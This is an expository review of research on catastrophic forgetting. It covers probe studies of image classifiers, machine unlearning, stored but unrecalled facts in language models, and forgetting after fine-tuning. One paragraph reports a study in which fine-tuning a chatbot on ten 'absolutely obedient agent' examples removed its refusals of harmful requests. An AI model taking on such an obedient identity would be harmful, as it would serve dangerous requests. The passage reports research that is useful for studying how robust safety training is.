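To look for a memory that a mouse no longer shows, neuroscientists have to label cells and switch them on with light. In an artificial network, a researcher can simply record the activity of every unit. It is harder to see whether that activity still distinguishes cats from dogs, so researchers check with a linear probe:

1. Train a network on task 1, such as telling five kinds of photograph apart, and measure its accuracy.
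2. Train it on task 2, with five other kinds of photograph and none from task 1.
3. Measure its accuracy on task 1 again. The drop is the forgetting that anyone using the network would notice.
4. Freeze the network's weights and train a new readout on its representations of the task 1 photographs, using the correct labels.
5. Test the new readout on other task 1 photographs.

If the new readout does much better than the network's own output, researchers usually conclude that much of the forgetting was a loss of access. To measure how much the representations themselves have lost, they also train a probe before task 2:

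*representation loss = probe accuracy before task 2 − probe accuracy after task 2*.

Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, give a simple example of how a network's output can mislead about what its hidden layers keep. Shuffling the units that feed into the readout would make the network fail completely, although every unit would still carry the same information. Training a new readout on the shuffled units would restore the accuracy.

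### The first probe results

Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, ran an early version of this test on three network designs. They split CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, into two tasks of five classes each. Each task had its own readout, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Network design | Task 1 accuracy before task 2 | Task 1 accuracy after task 2 | New readout after task 2 | New readout on an untrained network |
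|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 77% | 59% | 76% | 42% |
| VGG | 80% | 59% | 79% | 54% |
| DenseNet | 87% | 48% | 80% | 45% |

The new readouts recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy in two designs and most of it in the third. They could draw on every layer, and after task 2 they relied less on the last layers, where most of the damage was. When Ramasesh and colleagues restored the old weights in the last layers, accuracy on task 1 rose much more than when they restored those in the first layers.

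Davari and colleagues repeated the two-task experiment with a separate probe at each stage of the network. The ResNet's own accuracy on task 1 fell from about 85% to 64%, but the accuracy of a probe on its last stage fell only from 86% to 80%. The accuracy of probes on the first two stages rose by about one percentage point.

They also trained networks on ten CIFAR-100 tasks in a row. Accuracy on the first task fell from 82% to 21%, while a probe at the end still got 65%. With layers four times as wide, output accuracy was also 21% but a probe got 71%, so the outputs alone would have suggested that the extra width made no difference.

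### Choosing among too many answers

In *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, Trivedi and Melwani (2026) make the boldest claim for loss of access, concluding that it is the main reason for catastrophic forgetting. Their ResNet also learned CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, and its accuracy on the first task fell from 54.8% to zero. When they froze the rest of the network and trained a new readout on that task, accuracy rose to 41.5%, or 76% of the original.

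But zero is below the 10% that guessing among the ten old classes would give. The network was most likely choosing among all 100 classes and always picking a newer one. Van de Ven and colleagues call the setting where a network must choose among all the classes *class-incremental* learning. In *task-incremental* learning, the network is given the task each photograph belongs to and chooses only among that task's classes.

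A readout trained only on new classes learns never to give an old label, much as Postman thought people suppress a whole list of old answers at once. Trivedi and Melwani trained a new readout on the ten old classes alone, so it may have succeeded partly because it had fewer answers to choose from. Limiting the original readout to those ten classes too would have made the comparison fairer.

The evidence has other problems. Trivedi and Melwani count saved copies of the network from earlier stages as a sign that the knowledge is still stored, but a copy on a disk isn't evidence of what the network kept as it went on training. They also give the original accuracy as 54.8% in one place and 63.0% in another. If the higher figure is right, the new readout recovered 66% of it.

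### Why a little replay does not fix the readout

Replaying old examples during new training affects representations and readouts differently. In *Heads Collapse, Features Stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) varied the share of old photographs that networks kept for replay. A small share kept a probe's accuracy from falling much, but it took a far larger share to do the same for the network's own output. The gap between the two accuracies closed only when the network kept nearly all the old photographs.

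In one variant, networks with an unusually narrow last layer learned CIFAR-100 in four tasks and kept 5% of the old photographs. When a single readout covered all the classes, the networks' accuracy on old tasks fell by 52 points, while a probe's accuracy fell by only 26. When each task had its own readout, the networks' accuracy fell by 18 points and the probe's by 15. Much of the gap between the networks and the probe therefore seems to come from confusing one task's classes with another's.

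A small amount of replay can still help a readout considerably. In the ten-task experiment by Davari and colleagues, where each task had its own readout, storing five photographs per class raised the final output accuracy on the first task from 21% to 52% and the probe's accuracy from 65% to 74%.

Lanzillotta and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to how networks represent the few stored photographs. With enough training, the representations of stored photographs from one class become almost identical, while those of other photographs from the class stay more varied. Many different readouts then fit the stored photographs perfectly, but some misclassify the others.

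Suppose the last layer has two units, with activity *x* and *y*. All the stored cats produce (2, 0) and all the stored dogs produce (−2, 0). A readout that outputs "cat" when *x* is positive and "dog" when it is negative classifies them all correctly, but so does one that uses *x + 3y* instead of *x*. The stored photographs therefore give the network no basis for choosing between the two rules. If a new cat produces (1, −1), the first readout computes 1 and correctly outputs "cat", while the second computes 1 − 3 = −2 and outputs "dog".

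A probe avoids this mistake because it trains on all the old photographs, while the network's own readout trains on only the few kept for replay. So the gap partly reflects how much old data each readout got, which would explain why the gap disappears near 100% replay, when both have trained on the same photographs.

The same work describes something close to decay. Many training programs use *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step to keep the weights from growing too large. In the theory of Lanzillotta and colleagues, when there is no replay, what remains of an old class ends up in parts of the representation that new training no longer uses. Nothing there counteracts the shrinking, so after *t* steps the remaining signal is

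*signal(t) = signal(0) × (1 − ηλ)^t*,

where *η* is the step size and *λ* is the strength of the weight decay. With typical settings from their experiments (*η* = 0.1 and *λ* = 0.0001), the signal would halve in about 69,000 steps, a little over four tasks' worth of training. Thorndike's law of disuse describes such a network fairly well, except that the loss depends on further training and stops when training stops. Weight decay also has an opposite effect, because it keeps the activity for new classes from growing so strong that it drowns out what is left of the old ones.

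Networks pretrained on a large collection of photographs lost almost no probe accuracy, even with minimal replay. But pretraining may have already given these networks good representations of the old classes, in which case learning the task added little that they could lose.

### What the probe learns for itself

Critics of the reminder experiments had objected that a reminder might teach the animal something new. A probe certainly learns something new, because it is trained on labeled examples of the old task. It may learn to recognize cats from a network's general features, such as edges, colors and textures, even if the network never learned about cats.

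Trivedi and Melwani's results suggest that this matters a lot. A probe on the first stage of their network got 67% on the old task. The whole network had achieved only 55% just after learning that task, so the probe must have done more than recover the network's old answers. They don't report a probe on an untrained network, which would have shown how much of the 67% depended on any training of the network.

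Ramasesh and colleagues included an untrained network, and their new readouts clearly beat it. Random weights are therefore not good enough, but a network also learns about edges and textures from task 2. A better control is a network that has learned everything except the old task.

Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, trained networks on a series of 19 tasks, each with five classes of photographs from the MiniImageNet collection. As a control for each of the first nine tasks, they trained a second network on the same series without that task. Right after the task, a probe scored 12 to 23 percentage points higher on the network that had just learned it than on the control. By the end of the series, this advantage had shrunk to between 0.1 and 2.3 points, too little to distinguish reliably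 from zero.

Almost everything the probe could still find at the end was therefore something the network could have learned from the other tasks. Hess and colleagues argue that earlier researchers missed this because they measured forgetting in absolute terms. They propose dividing the loss by what the network had gained:

*relative forgetting = (accuracy right after learning − accuracy later) / (accuracy right after learning − accuracy just before learning)*.

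Suppose a network's accuracy on a task is 20% before it learns the task, 86% right after and 25% later. It has lost 61 of the 66 points it gained, or 92%. A probe of its hidden layers might score 72%, 86% and 74% at the same times. The probe has lost 12 of the 14 points it gained, or 86%. In the experiments, forgetting by this measure was about equal in the output and the hidden layers, except on the first few tasks, where the network learned general features that later tasks kept refreshing.

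The lost features were also useful. Hess and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every task and trained a probe on the combined representations of all the copies. On a new task, this probe scored 36.5 points higher than one on an untrained network, compared with 24.9 points higher for a probe on the ordinary network, which had forgotten along the way.

They also found that replaying 20 stored photographs per class reduced relative forgetting. But when they compared the network with one that had skipped the task, they saw no clear sign that anything specific to the task had survived. This casts some doubt on the claim that small amounts of replay protect representations, since Lanzillotta and colleagues did not make that comparison. Replay may mostly have preserved features that the network also learns from other tasks.

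Hess and colleagues' result is the best evidence of storage loss in these classifiers, though it doesn't prove that every trace was gone. Probes can perform equally well on two networks with different weights, and a savings test might reveal the difference. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) also found partial loss, using another method. It translated a network's current representations back into its old ones with a linear formula, which restored most of the accuracy on the first task. Recovery was incomplete for all but one of the training methods it tested.

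### Removing a class on purpose

People sometimes want a network to forget data, for example when someone asks a company to delete theirs. The surest method is to train a new network without that data, but this takes a lot of computation. *Machine unlearning* methods try to get the same result by adjusting the existing network.

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, used several such methods to remove one class, airplanes, from networks trained on CIFAR-10. They then trained probes on all ten classes. In a separate test of savings, they retrained the networks on five airplane photographs and counted how many passes the networks needed to recognize 90% of new ones.

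| Network | Its own accuracy on the removed class | Probe accuracy on the removed class | Passes needed to relearn the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 98% | Not tested |
| Trained from scratch without the class | 0% | 45% | 44 to 48, in 7 of 10 networks |
| SCRUB method | 0% | 46% | 4 to 5, but it then got all the other classes wrong |
| SSD method | 0% | 70% | 25 to 35 |
| POUR-D method | 0% | 70% | 15 to 16, in 2 of 3 runs |
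| Amnesiac method | 0% | 75% | Never relearned it in 3 runs |
| POUR-P method | 0% | 83% | Not reported |

Judged by their outputs, all these methods had removed the class completely. The probe results differ, but they should be compared with the 45% for a network that had never trained on the class. All the networks had some earlier training on CIFAR-100, which probably helped the probes. Training on airplanes had added 53 points to the probe's accuracy. SSD, POUR-D, Amnesiac and POUR-P left between 25 and 38 of those points, or roughly half to three-quarters.

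The savings test and the probes gave similar results for SSD and POUR-D, whose networks relearned the class faster than new networks learned it and kept most of their accuracy on other classes. The results differed for Amnesiac, where a probe could easily find the class but the network did not relearn it. SCRUB relearned fastest, but presumably only by labeling everything an airplane. Yong and colleagues point out that relearning speed means little unless the network also keeps its other abilities.

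Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, studied removal in networks so small that they could read the knowledge in the weights. Each network received a row of true-or-false inputs and had to detect whether any of several rules was satisfied. One rule might require inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 all to be true. They erased one rule in three ways:

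- running training in reverse, to increase the network's errors on the rule
- training a copy further on the rule, then subtracting the resulting change from the original weights
- training a new network to imitate the original, using only data without the rule

They then trained the networks on the other rules alone. Within 60 passes, the erased rule came back in 83% of the runs that had used subtraction and 46% of those that had used reversed training, but it never came back in the imitators.

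The first two methods had barely changed the weights that encoded the rule. The later training moved the weights almost straight back toward their original values, much as relearning a few associations had restored others in Hinton and Plaut's network. An imitator had no such values to return to because it never had the rule.

Kodama and colleagues measured recovery by how often a network detected the erased rule when it was satisfied. They did not count false alarms, so a network that answered "yes" more readily would also have seemed to recover. The imitators went through the same training without recovering, which makes this explanation less likely. The movement of the weights also supports real recovery.

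### Which readout may be used?

Saying that "the information is still there" means little without specifying who or what has to use it. A large enough readout attached to the first layer would practically be a new network and could learn to recognize cats from scratch. With no limit on the readout, almost any network that still passes on the details of a photograph would count as having lost nothing.

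Requiring the readout to be linear is sensible, but the result still depends on how much old data the readout gets. Davari and colleagues tried one that needed much less data, only five photographs per class. It averaged the representations of each class's photographs and assigned each new photograph to the class with the nearest average. On a network trained to keep the representations of same-class photographs close together, this readout reached 48% accuracy on the first of ten tasks.

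The strictest option is to use an existing readout without retraining it. In *Hippocampal consolidation without replay in fully fine-tuned networks* (2026), an intervention lowered a language model's accuracy on earlier classes by at least 80 points. A probe trained on the altered model could still separate those classes, but a probe trained on a run without the intervention could not when applied unchanged to the altered model.

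The right choice depends on the purpose. Someone who has to delete data should test what a determined person could recover, by using a powerful readout and comparing the result with a network that never had the data. But a person who uses a classifier at work, and has none of the old photographs, gets only what the classifier's own readout can produce.

A new readout is a poor equivalent of a retrieval cue in human memory. Tulving and Pearlstone's students recalled more words when they saw the word "weapons", though it didn't teach them which weapons had been on the list. Telling a network which task a photograph belongs to is a closer equivalent. It narrows the possible answers but changes no weights and supplies no labeled examples, so any accuracy it restores beyond guessing must come from what the network already holds.

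## Facts a language model stores but does not recall, 2023 to 2026

The classifiers once gave the right answers and later stopped. A network can also hold information that it has never been able to produce on request, which is a failure of access without forgetting.

Researchers have studied this mainly in language models, the networks behind chatbots. A language model learns from a huge collection of text by predicting each *token*, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. It answers questions the same way, one token at a time. Continuing a text that states a fact is therefore a different ability from answering a question about that fact.

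### Facts that work in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". They presented each of 30 facts in 30 wordings, always with the description before the name. The model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when given the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when given the name. For other facts, taught with the name first, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one when given the description. It could easily reverse a fact that was in the prompt, so it was capable of the inference.

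The team found a similar pattern with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, 79% of the time. Given the names of those same parents, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because the team didn't know how often each fact appeared in each order in GPT-4's training data.

The reverse fact may be stored but out of reach, or it may never have been stored. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that training on "A is B" directly strengthens only the prediction of B from A. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that in a simplified model trained only this way, the weights that would link B back to A end up at zero, so that model has no reverse association to recall.

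*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) showed that training on text in both directions helps models answer questions about a fact both ways. But *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found signs that even models that can do this store the two directions of a fact as separate entries.

### Memorized but not extractable

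In the same month as the reversal experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) reported in *Physics of Language Models* that models can fail to recall memorized facts even when the question does not reverse them. They trained small language models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work, always in that order. The models memorized the biographies almost perfectly. Allen-Zhu and Li then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half the people and asked the same questions about the other half. The models answered 9.7% of those questions correctly.

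When each person had five biographies, with different wordings and the sentences shuffled, the models got 96.6% right.

Probes showed why. In models that had read one fixed biography per person, a probe just after the name identified the employer about 2% of the time, hardly better than always guessing the most common one. Accuracy jumped to nearly 100% only at the words just before the employer. The models had apparently learned something like "born on October 2, 1996, studied communications at MIT, so works at Meta", with no direct link from the name to the employer. In models that had read varied biographies, a probe could identify all six facts right after the name.

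The models could complete the biography, so the employer was stored in their weights, but the name alone was not a good cue for recalling it. This resembles encoding specificity in people, where a cue works only if the learner stored it with the memory. Later training on questions did not fix the problem. Mixing questions about half of the people into the original training worked much better, and the models then answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half correctly.

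These experiments show that a model can store a fact without being able to use it. But the experiments used invented facts, and the worst failures came from facts presented in one fixed form. Text on the internet repeats many facts in different ways, so it was unclear how often large commercial models fail like this.

### Separate tests of storage and recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI on WikiProfile, their test of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

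They tested whether a model had stored a fact, which they call *encoding*, by giving it the original passage cut off just before the answer. The passages averaged 116 words. In one version the model had to continue the text, and in the other the passage ended with a question. They tested recall by asking four questions without the passage. Two were direct questions, whose answer comes later in the original sentence, and two were reverse questions, whose answer comes earlier.

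The model answered each passage test and each question eight times, and passed if more than half of its gradable answers were right. A fact counted as encoded if the model passed at least one of the two passage tests, and as known if it passed all four questions. The team ran the four questions with and without *thinking*, which means letting a model write intermediate text before it answers. They did not allow thinking in the passage tests, because a model might work out an answer it had not stored.

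The results sort each fact into one of five profiles.

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without thinking | 61.6% | 72.2% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 21.5% | 14.9% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 12.2% | 10.9% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
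| Encoding failure | No | No | 4.0% | 1.6% | 23.1% | 85.2% |

The strongest models had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, GPT-5 failed to recall 33.7% of all the facts even though it had encoded them. With thinking, it recalled 64% of these, or 21.5% of all the facts. Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 25.8% without thinking and recovered 58% of those with thinking. Across the models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not recalled without it.

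Of the two Gemma models, the one with 27 billion weights had far fewer encoding failures than the 1-billion-weight model. It had more recall failures, because it had stored many more facts that it could fail to recall.

Models also failed on rare facts mainly because they could not recall them. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth. It could directly recall 63% of the encoded rare facts and 85% of the encoded popular ones.

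### Where Oasis first played

Calderon and colleagues use the example of the rock band Oasis, which played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. Suppose a model is given a passage about the band that stops just before the club's name, and it continues with "the Boardwalk" in seven of eight attempts. The fact then counts as encoded. Without the passage, the model correctly answers where Oasis first played in six of eight attempts. But when asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, it answers "Oasis" only once, so the fact does not count as known. If thinking raises the model's accuracy above half on all four questions, the profile is "recall with thinking".

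Thinking might have helped the model retrieve the fact, perhaps by bringing up Oasis's early days in Manchester. The model might instead have made an educated guess, reasoning that Oasis came from Manchester and that new bands there often played at the Boardwalk. Or its answers might have become more varied, so that some were right by luck.

Luck is the easiest of these to rule out. Models trained to think became more consistent, answering more questions correctly nearly every time, and varied guessing would not do that. (The Gemma models, which only received an instruction to reason step by step, became less consistent.)

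Educated guessing is harder to rule out. Thinking let these models answer correctly on less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded, which suggests they seldom worked out answers from scratch. But GPT-5 had failed to encode only about 100 facts, and a model missing one fact about Oasis may also lack the others it would need for a good guess.

Thinking changes none of the model's weights and brings in no outside information, so the main objection to reminder experiments in animals, that the reminder may cause relearning, does not apply here.

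### Does completing a passage prove storage?

The passages serve as cues, like Tulving and Pearlstone's category names, but are far more informative. For example, a 116-word passage about a Manchester band provides a lot of information about where the band might have played.

Calderon and colleagues tried to choose facts that nobody could guess from the passage. The smallest Gemma model had encoded only 14% of them, so the answers are not obvious from the passages alone. But a stronger model is also better at guessing, so a useful control would be passages about events after a model's training ended, which it cannot have stored.

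The standard for knowing a fact is also stricter than the standard for encoding it, because it requires passing all four tests rather than at least one of two. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of passing any single test, with or without the passage, and that the results are independent. It passes at least one of two tests 1 − 0.2² = 96% of the time, and all four 0.8⁴ = 41% of the time. The model would appear to have stored nearly all the facts but to fail to recall most of them, even though the passage made no difference.

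Real results for the same fact are not independent, so the distortion must be smaller than this, but it still matters. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 83% of the facts it had encoded and both reverse questions for 74%, but all four for only 65%. It therefore failed to recall 35% of its encoded facts when all four answers were required, but only 17% when judged on direct questions alone. The gap between storage and recall is real, but its size depends heavily on what counts as knowing a fact.

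The team also concluded that the reversal curse is a problem of recall. When the models could choose from four answers, they did about as well on reverse questions as on direct ones, or better. But a model that sees "Oasis" among the options can use a stored link from Oasis to the Boardwalk, even if it has no link in the other direction. The passage tests also check only the forward direction. The results show that the model has stored the fact in some form, but not that it has stored the reverse association.

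### Cues that a model makes for itself

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied why thinking helps language models answer simple factual questions. They replaced the thinking of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated many times. On one set of questions, accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% with this meaningless text, probably because the text gave the network more steps of computation before it answered.

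Relevant facts helped more. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking turned off, the model gave a wrong name. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and got the answer right. The team then turned thinking off again and gave the model the facts it had listed, except the statement that identified the tenth king, and it still answered correctly. When given filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. The facts about the earlier kings, which the model had produced itself, seem to have worked as retrieval cues.

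Such cues can also mislead the model. When every fact it recalled while thinking was true, 41% of its final answers were right, compared with 26% when at least one fact was false. Some of this difference arises because hard questions lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained between answers to the same question.

### Giving the model the start of the answer

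People with a word on the tip of their tongue can often produce it after hearing its first sound. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 language models the first token of the right answer and let them continue. In English, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on questions whose answers were longer than one token.

The cue might have helped the models guess the answers rather than recall them. A model that is asked which city hosted the 1900 Olympics and given a "P" might answer "Paris" without having stored the fact. To test this, the team used questions where the right start was not among the model's likely choices. They compared the right start with a wrong one that suited the same type of answer and to which the model had assigned about the same probability. If the cue only helped with guessing, the model should have continued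 both starts with equal confidence. In four models, confidence was higher after the right start for 60% to 67% of the questions, where chance would give 50%.

So the models had stored something about many of these answers. But the preference is modest, and some of the corrected answers were probably good guesses.

### Answers a model never gives

A year before the work on thinking, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, had looked for stored facts inside the network. They asked three fairly small models about 1,700 questions and collected 1,000 answers to each, adding the correct answer if it had not come up. They then measured how well different scores separated right answers from wrong ones:

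*K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer*.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and one of the models usually answered "BMW". The list had two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The model gave the right answer a higher probability in three of the pairs (*K* = 0.375). When the team asked the model to judge each answer, it rated the right one higher in five. A linear probe of the model's internal activity ranked the right answer higher in all eight.

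On average, the probe's *K* was 40% higher than that of the best score based on the models' outputs, and the gap ranged from 14% to 57% across models. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

This probe had a fairer test than the probes used on image classifiers, because the team trained it on different questions and so did not teach it the answers. It may still have learned what a plausible answer looks like in general. A stricter test would check whether the probe rejects wrong answers that the model had also never produced.

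The team also tried to improve the models' answers with the probe. Choosing the answer it ranked highest among the 1,000 raised average accuracy from 21% to 24%. Accuracy would have reached 32% if the list had always included the correct answer, so most of the possible gain was lost on questions for which the models never generated it.

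## Language models after further training, 2023 to 2026

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually fine-tune it to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests, write code or solve mathematical problems. Some of its older abilities then seem to get worse.

In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2023) found that rewording a request could restore abilities a model seemed to have lost in fine-tuning. They argued that a model infers from the prompt which task to do, and that fine-tuning biases this inference toward the tasks in the new data. The model may then do the wrong task while still being able to do the right one. Rewording a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't have retrained the model. The new wording could have made the task easier, but a researcher can check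 for that by giving the same wording to the model from before fine-tuning.

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such a failure. When asked who was president of the United States, a model with extra training on code may respond and then write a program, often with an answer inside the code. A grading program can easily miss that answer. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt reduced the problem.

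### Old facts that come back after retraining

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) introduced the term *spurious forgetting* for cases where a model performs worse on old material but still stores the knowledge it needs. They began with Llama 2 7B Chat, a chatbot that resisted every harmful request in a standard test. They trained it for ten passes on ten examples that gave it the identity of an absolutely obedient agent, and its safety score fell from 100% to zero. They then trained it for ten passes on ten refusals, and the score rose to about 99%.

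Zheng and colleagues thought it implausible that training on ten examples could erase what a model had learned from more than 100,000. They may be right, but training on ten refusals might be enough to make a capable model refuse even without any earlier safety training, so this recovery could be relearning.

Their experiment with invented people is much harder to explain that way. They trained a model from random weights on statements about 100,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birthday and an employer. They then trained it to answer questions about these people, and after that to answer questions about 20,000 new ones. Its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 steps of this last stage.

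To find out whether the old facts had survived, the team copied the model at different points in training, retrained each copy for a single pass on questions about half of the old people, and tested it on the other half. The retraining contained no facts about the people in the test, so it could only teach the model how to answer. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and a copy from the end of the training on new people scored 96%. The missing four points may be a real loss of facts.

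Zheng and colleagues summarize their view as

*task performance = task alignment + underlying knowledge*,

where *task alignment* is the ability to apply knowledge to a particular task. The first 150 steps changed the weights in nearly the same directions as the training on the old questions had, apparently undoing it. Later steps moved the weights in different directions, especially in the layers nearest the input.

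Keeping those layers fixed raised the final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%. Replaying a fifth of the old data raised it to 77%. Several established methods for preventing forgetting reached at most 23% unless they also interfered with learning the new questions.

"Task alignment" is a rather vague explanation. The old and new questions had the same form, so it isn't obvious why training on the new ones should make a model worse at answering the old ones. In October 2026, Palit and colleagues proposed a more exact mechanism.

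### A collapse that reverses itself

Palit and colleagues also used invented people with six attributes each. They randomly split the possible answers for each attribute into two halves. For example, Boston might be in the first half of the hometowns and Lisbon in the second.

| Set | Number of people | Where their answers come from | When the network learns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | First half | Original training |
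| B | 2,000 | Second half | Original training |
| B' | 500 | Second half | Fine-tuning, in one experiment |
| C | 500 | Both halves | Fine-tuning, in another experiment |

The network was a small *transformer*, the design behind current language models. It learned A and B together until it recalled every fact, then trained only on new people, with no replay.

When the network trained on the new people in set C, its recall of the old facts declined slowly and steadily. When a standard transformer trained on set B' instead, its recall of A fell to 53% within 30 steps, climbed back to 93% as training on B' continued, and then slowly declined to 75%. Palit and colleagues call these phases collapse, recovery and erosion. Recall of B barely changed during the collapse.

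The recovery can't be relearning, because fine-tuning included no one from A and B' used none of A's answers. It is also clearer evidence that knowledge survived than the small recovery Harvey and Stone found in an early network, because a network that again gives the right hometown for a particular person must have kept that fact.

### How new facts hide old ones

To explain the collapse, Palit and colleagues built a much smaller network that behaves in the same way. It stores each fact as a *key*, which represents the question, linked to an answer. Questions about two people's hometowns share most of their words, so their keys have a part in common:

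*key = √α × μ + √(1 − α) × e*.

Here *μ* is a list of numbers that all keys share, *e* is a random list specific to one fact, and *α*, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the shared part. The squares of the numbers in each list add up to 1. Random lists with this many entries hardly overlap, so the overlap between the keys of two different facts is close to *α*.

The first layer turns a key into a representation *h*, and the readout turns *h* into a score for each answer. As in the network with two weights, correcting a new fact also moves the representation of every old fact whose key overlaps with the new one. Averaged over all the new facts, the movement is approximately

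*dh/dt = −α × δ*,

where *dh/dt* is the rate at which an old representation moves and *δ* is the average error signal of the new facts. The error signal is the direction in which a change in a fact's representation would increase its error fastest, so training moves the opposite way. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on which old fact it is. All the old representations therefore move together, at a speed set by the shared part of the keys.

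They move far toward one half of the answers only if the new facts consistently push them that way. At the start of training on B', the network's guesses for the new people are spread over both halves, but all the right answers are in the second, so each correction pushes toward the second half. With C, half the right answers are in the first half, so the pushes toward the two halves largely cancel out.

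Suppose someone in A comes from Boston, and the network gives Boston a score of 6, Denver 2 and Lisbon 1. Only Lisbon is in the second half. If the common shift adds 7 to the score of every answer in the second half, Lisbon's score rises to 8 and Lisbon becomes the network's answer. But Boston still scores higher than Denver, 6 to 2, and subtracting the 7 would make Boston the network's answer again.

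The measurements are consistent with this explanation. Palit and colleagues checked how often A's right answers still ranked first among the answers in A's half. They also tested what happened when they subtracted the average change in scores from each old fact.

| Network | A recalled at the bottom of the collapse | Right answer still first within A's half | A recalled after subtracting the common change |
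|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest network | 17% | 93% | 100% |
| Transformer with attention layers only | 12% | 86% | Nearly all |
| Transformer of the usual design | 53% | 97% | 99% |

In the transformers, they averaged the change over all 2,000 people in A, separately for each attribute. That average contains no information about where any one person comes from, so subtracting it cannot have supplied the missing answers.

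The common shift by itself caused only part of the collapse. When Palit and colleagues kept only the common part of the change, recall fell less than it had in the trained transformers. The shift brought recall of many old facts close to failing, and smaller changes specific to each fact made it fail.

### Why the shift goes away again

The recovery depends on *normalization*, a step in every transformer that rescales a representation to a fixed length. If the part specific to one fact has a length of 3 and there is no common shift, that part gets the full fixed length after normalization. A common shift of 4 at right angles to it raises the total length to 5 (because 3² + 4² = 5²), so the specific part gets only 3/5 of the fixed length. As the shift grows, normalization shrinks the part that distinguishes one fact from another.

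At first this shift helps the network learn B'. The network starts with confident but wrong guesses about the new people, and the shift reduces its errors by weakening those guesses. Once the network has learned the right answer for each new person, the shift obscures useful information. Further training therefore reduces the shift, and since old and new representations move together, the facts of A become accessible again.

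In symbols, let *s* be the size of the shift, *σ* the length of the part specific to each new fact, and *d* the number of units in the representation. Let *g* be how strongly the shared direction favors the right answers over the network's current guesses, and *f* how strongly the specific parts favor them. Then, approximately,

*ds/dt = α√d × σ(σg − sf) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)*.

Everything outside the first pair of brackets is positive, so the shift grows when *σg − sf* is positive and shrinks when it is negative. The shared direction can favor one half of the answers but can't separate the right answer from the others in that half, so *g* soon falls close to zero. If *σ* = 3, *s* = 4, *g* = 0 and *f* = −2, then *σg − sf* is +8 and the shift grows. When the network has learned the new facts and *f* has risen to +2, *σg − sf* is −8 and the shift shrinks.

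Without normalization, the equation is *ds/dt = αg*, which has no term that pulls the shift back. In this case, the smallest network never recovered the facts of A.

This also explains why the recovery takes a while. The smallest network had 128 new facts and an *α* of 0.5. A single new fact's error affects its own representation with a weight of 1/128, while the errors shared by all the new facts affect every representation with a weight of 0.5, which is 64 times as large. The network therefore learns what the facts have in common long before it learns them individually.

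If this account is right, recovery should begin at a certain stage of learning the new facts, not after a fixed number of steps. When Palit and colleagues varied the learning rate and the number of examples per step, the low point in the attention-only transformer moved from step 34 to step 100. But at each low point, the network had learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts. With fewer new people, the low point came at a later stage of learning. The theory allows this because the timing of recovery depends on the sign of *f*, not on the accuracy itself.

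### Slow changes to individual facts

Recovery was never complete. Two random keys overlap slightly, so learning each new fact also slightly shifts the network's output for each old one. These shifts differ between old facts, and normalization does not reverse them. When the smallest network got a fact from A wrong, it gave the answer of the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as the answer of a random new fact.

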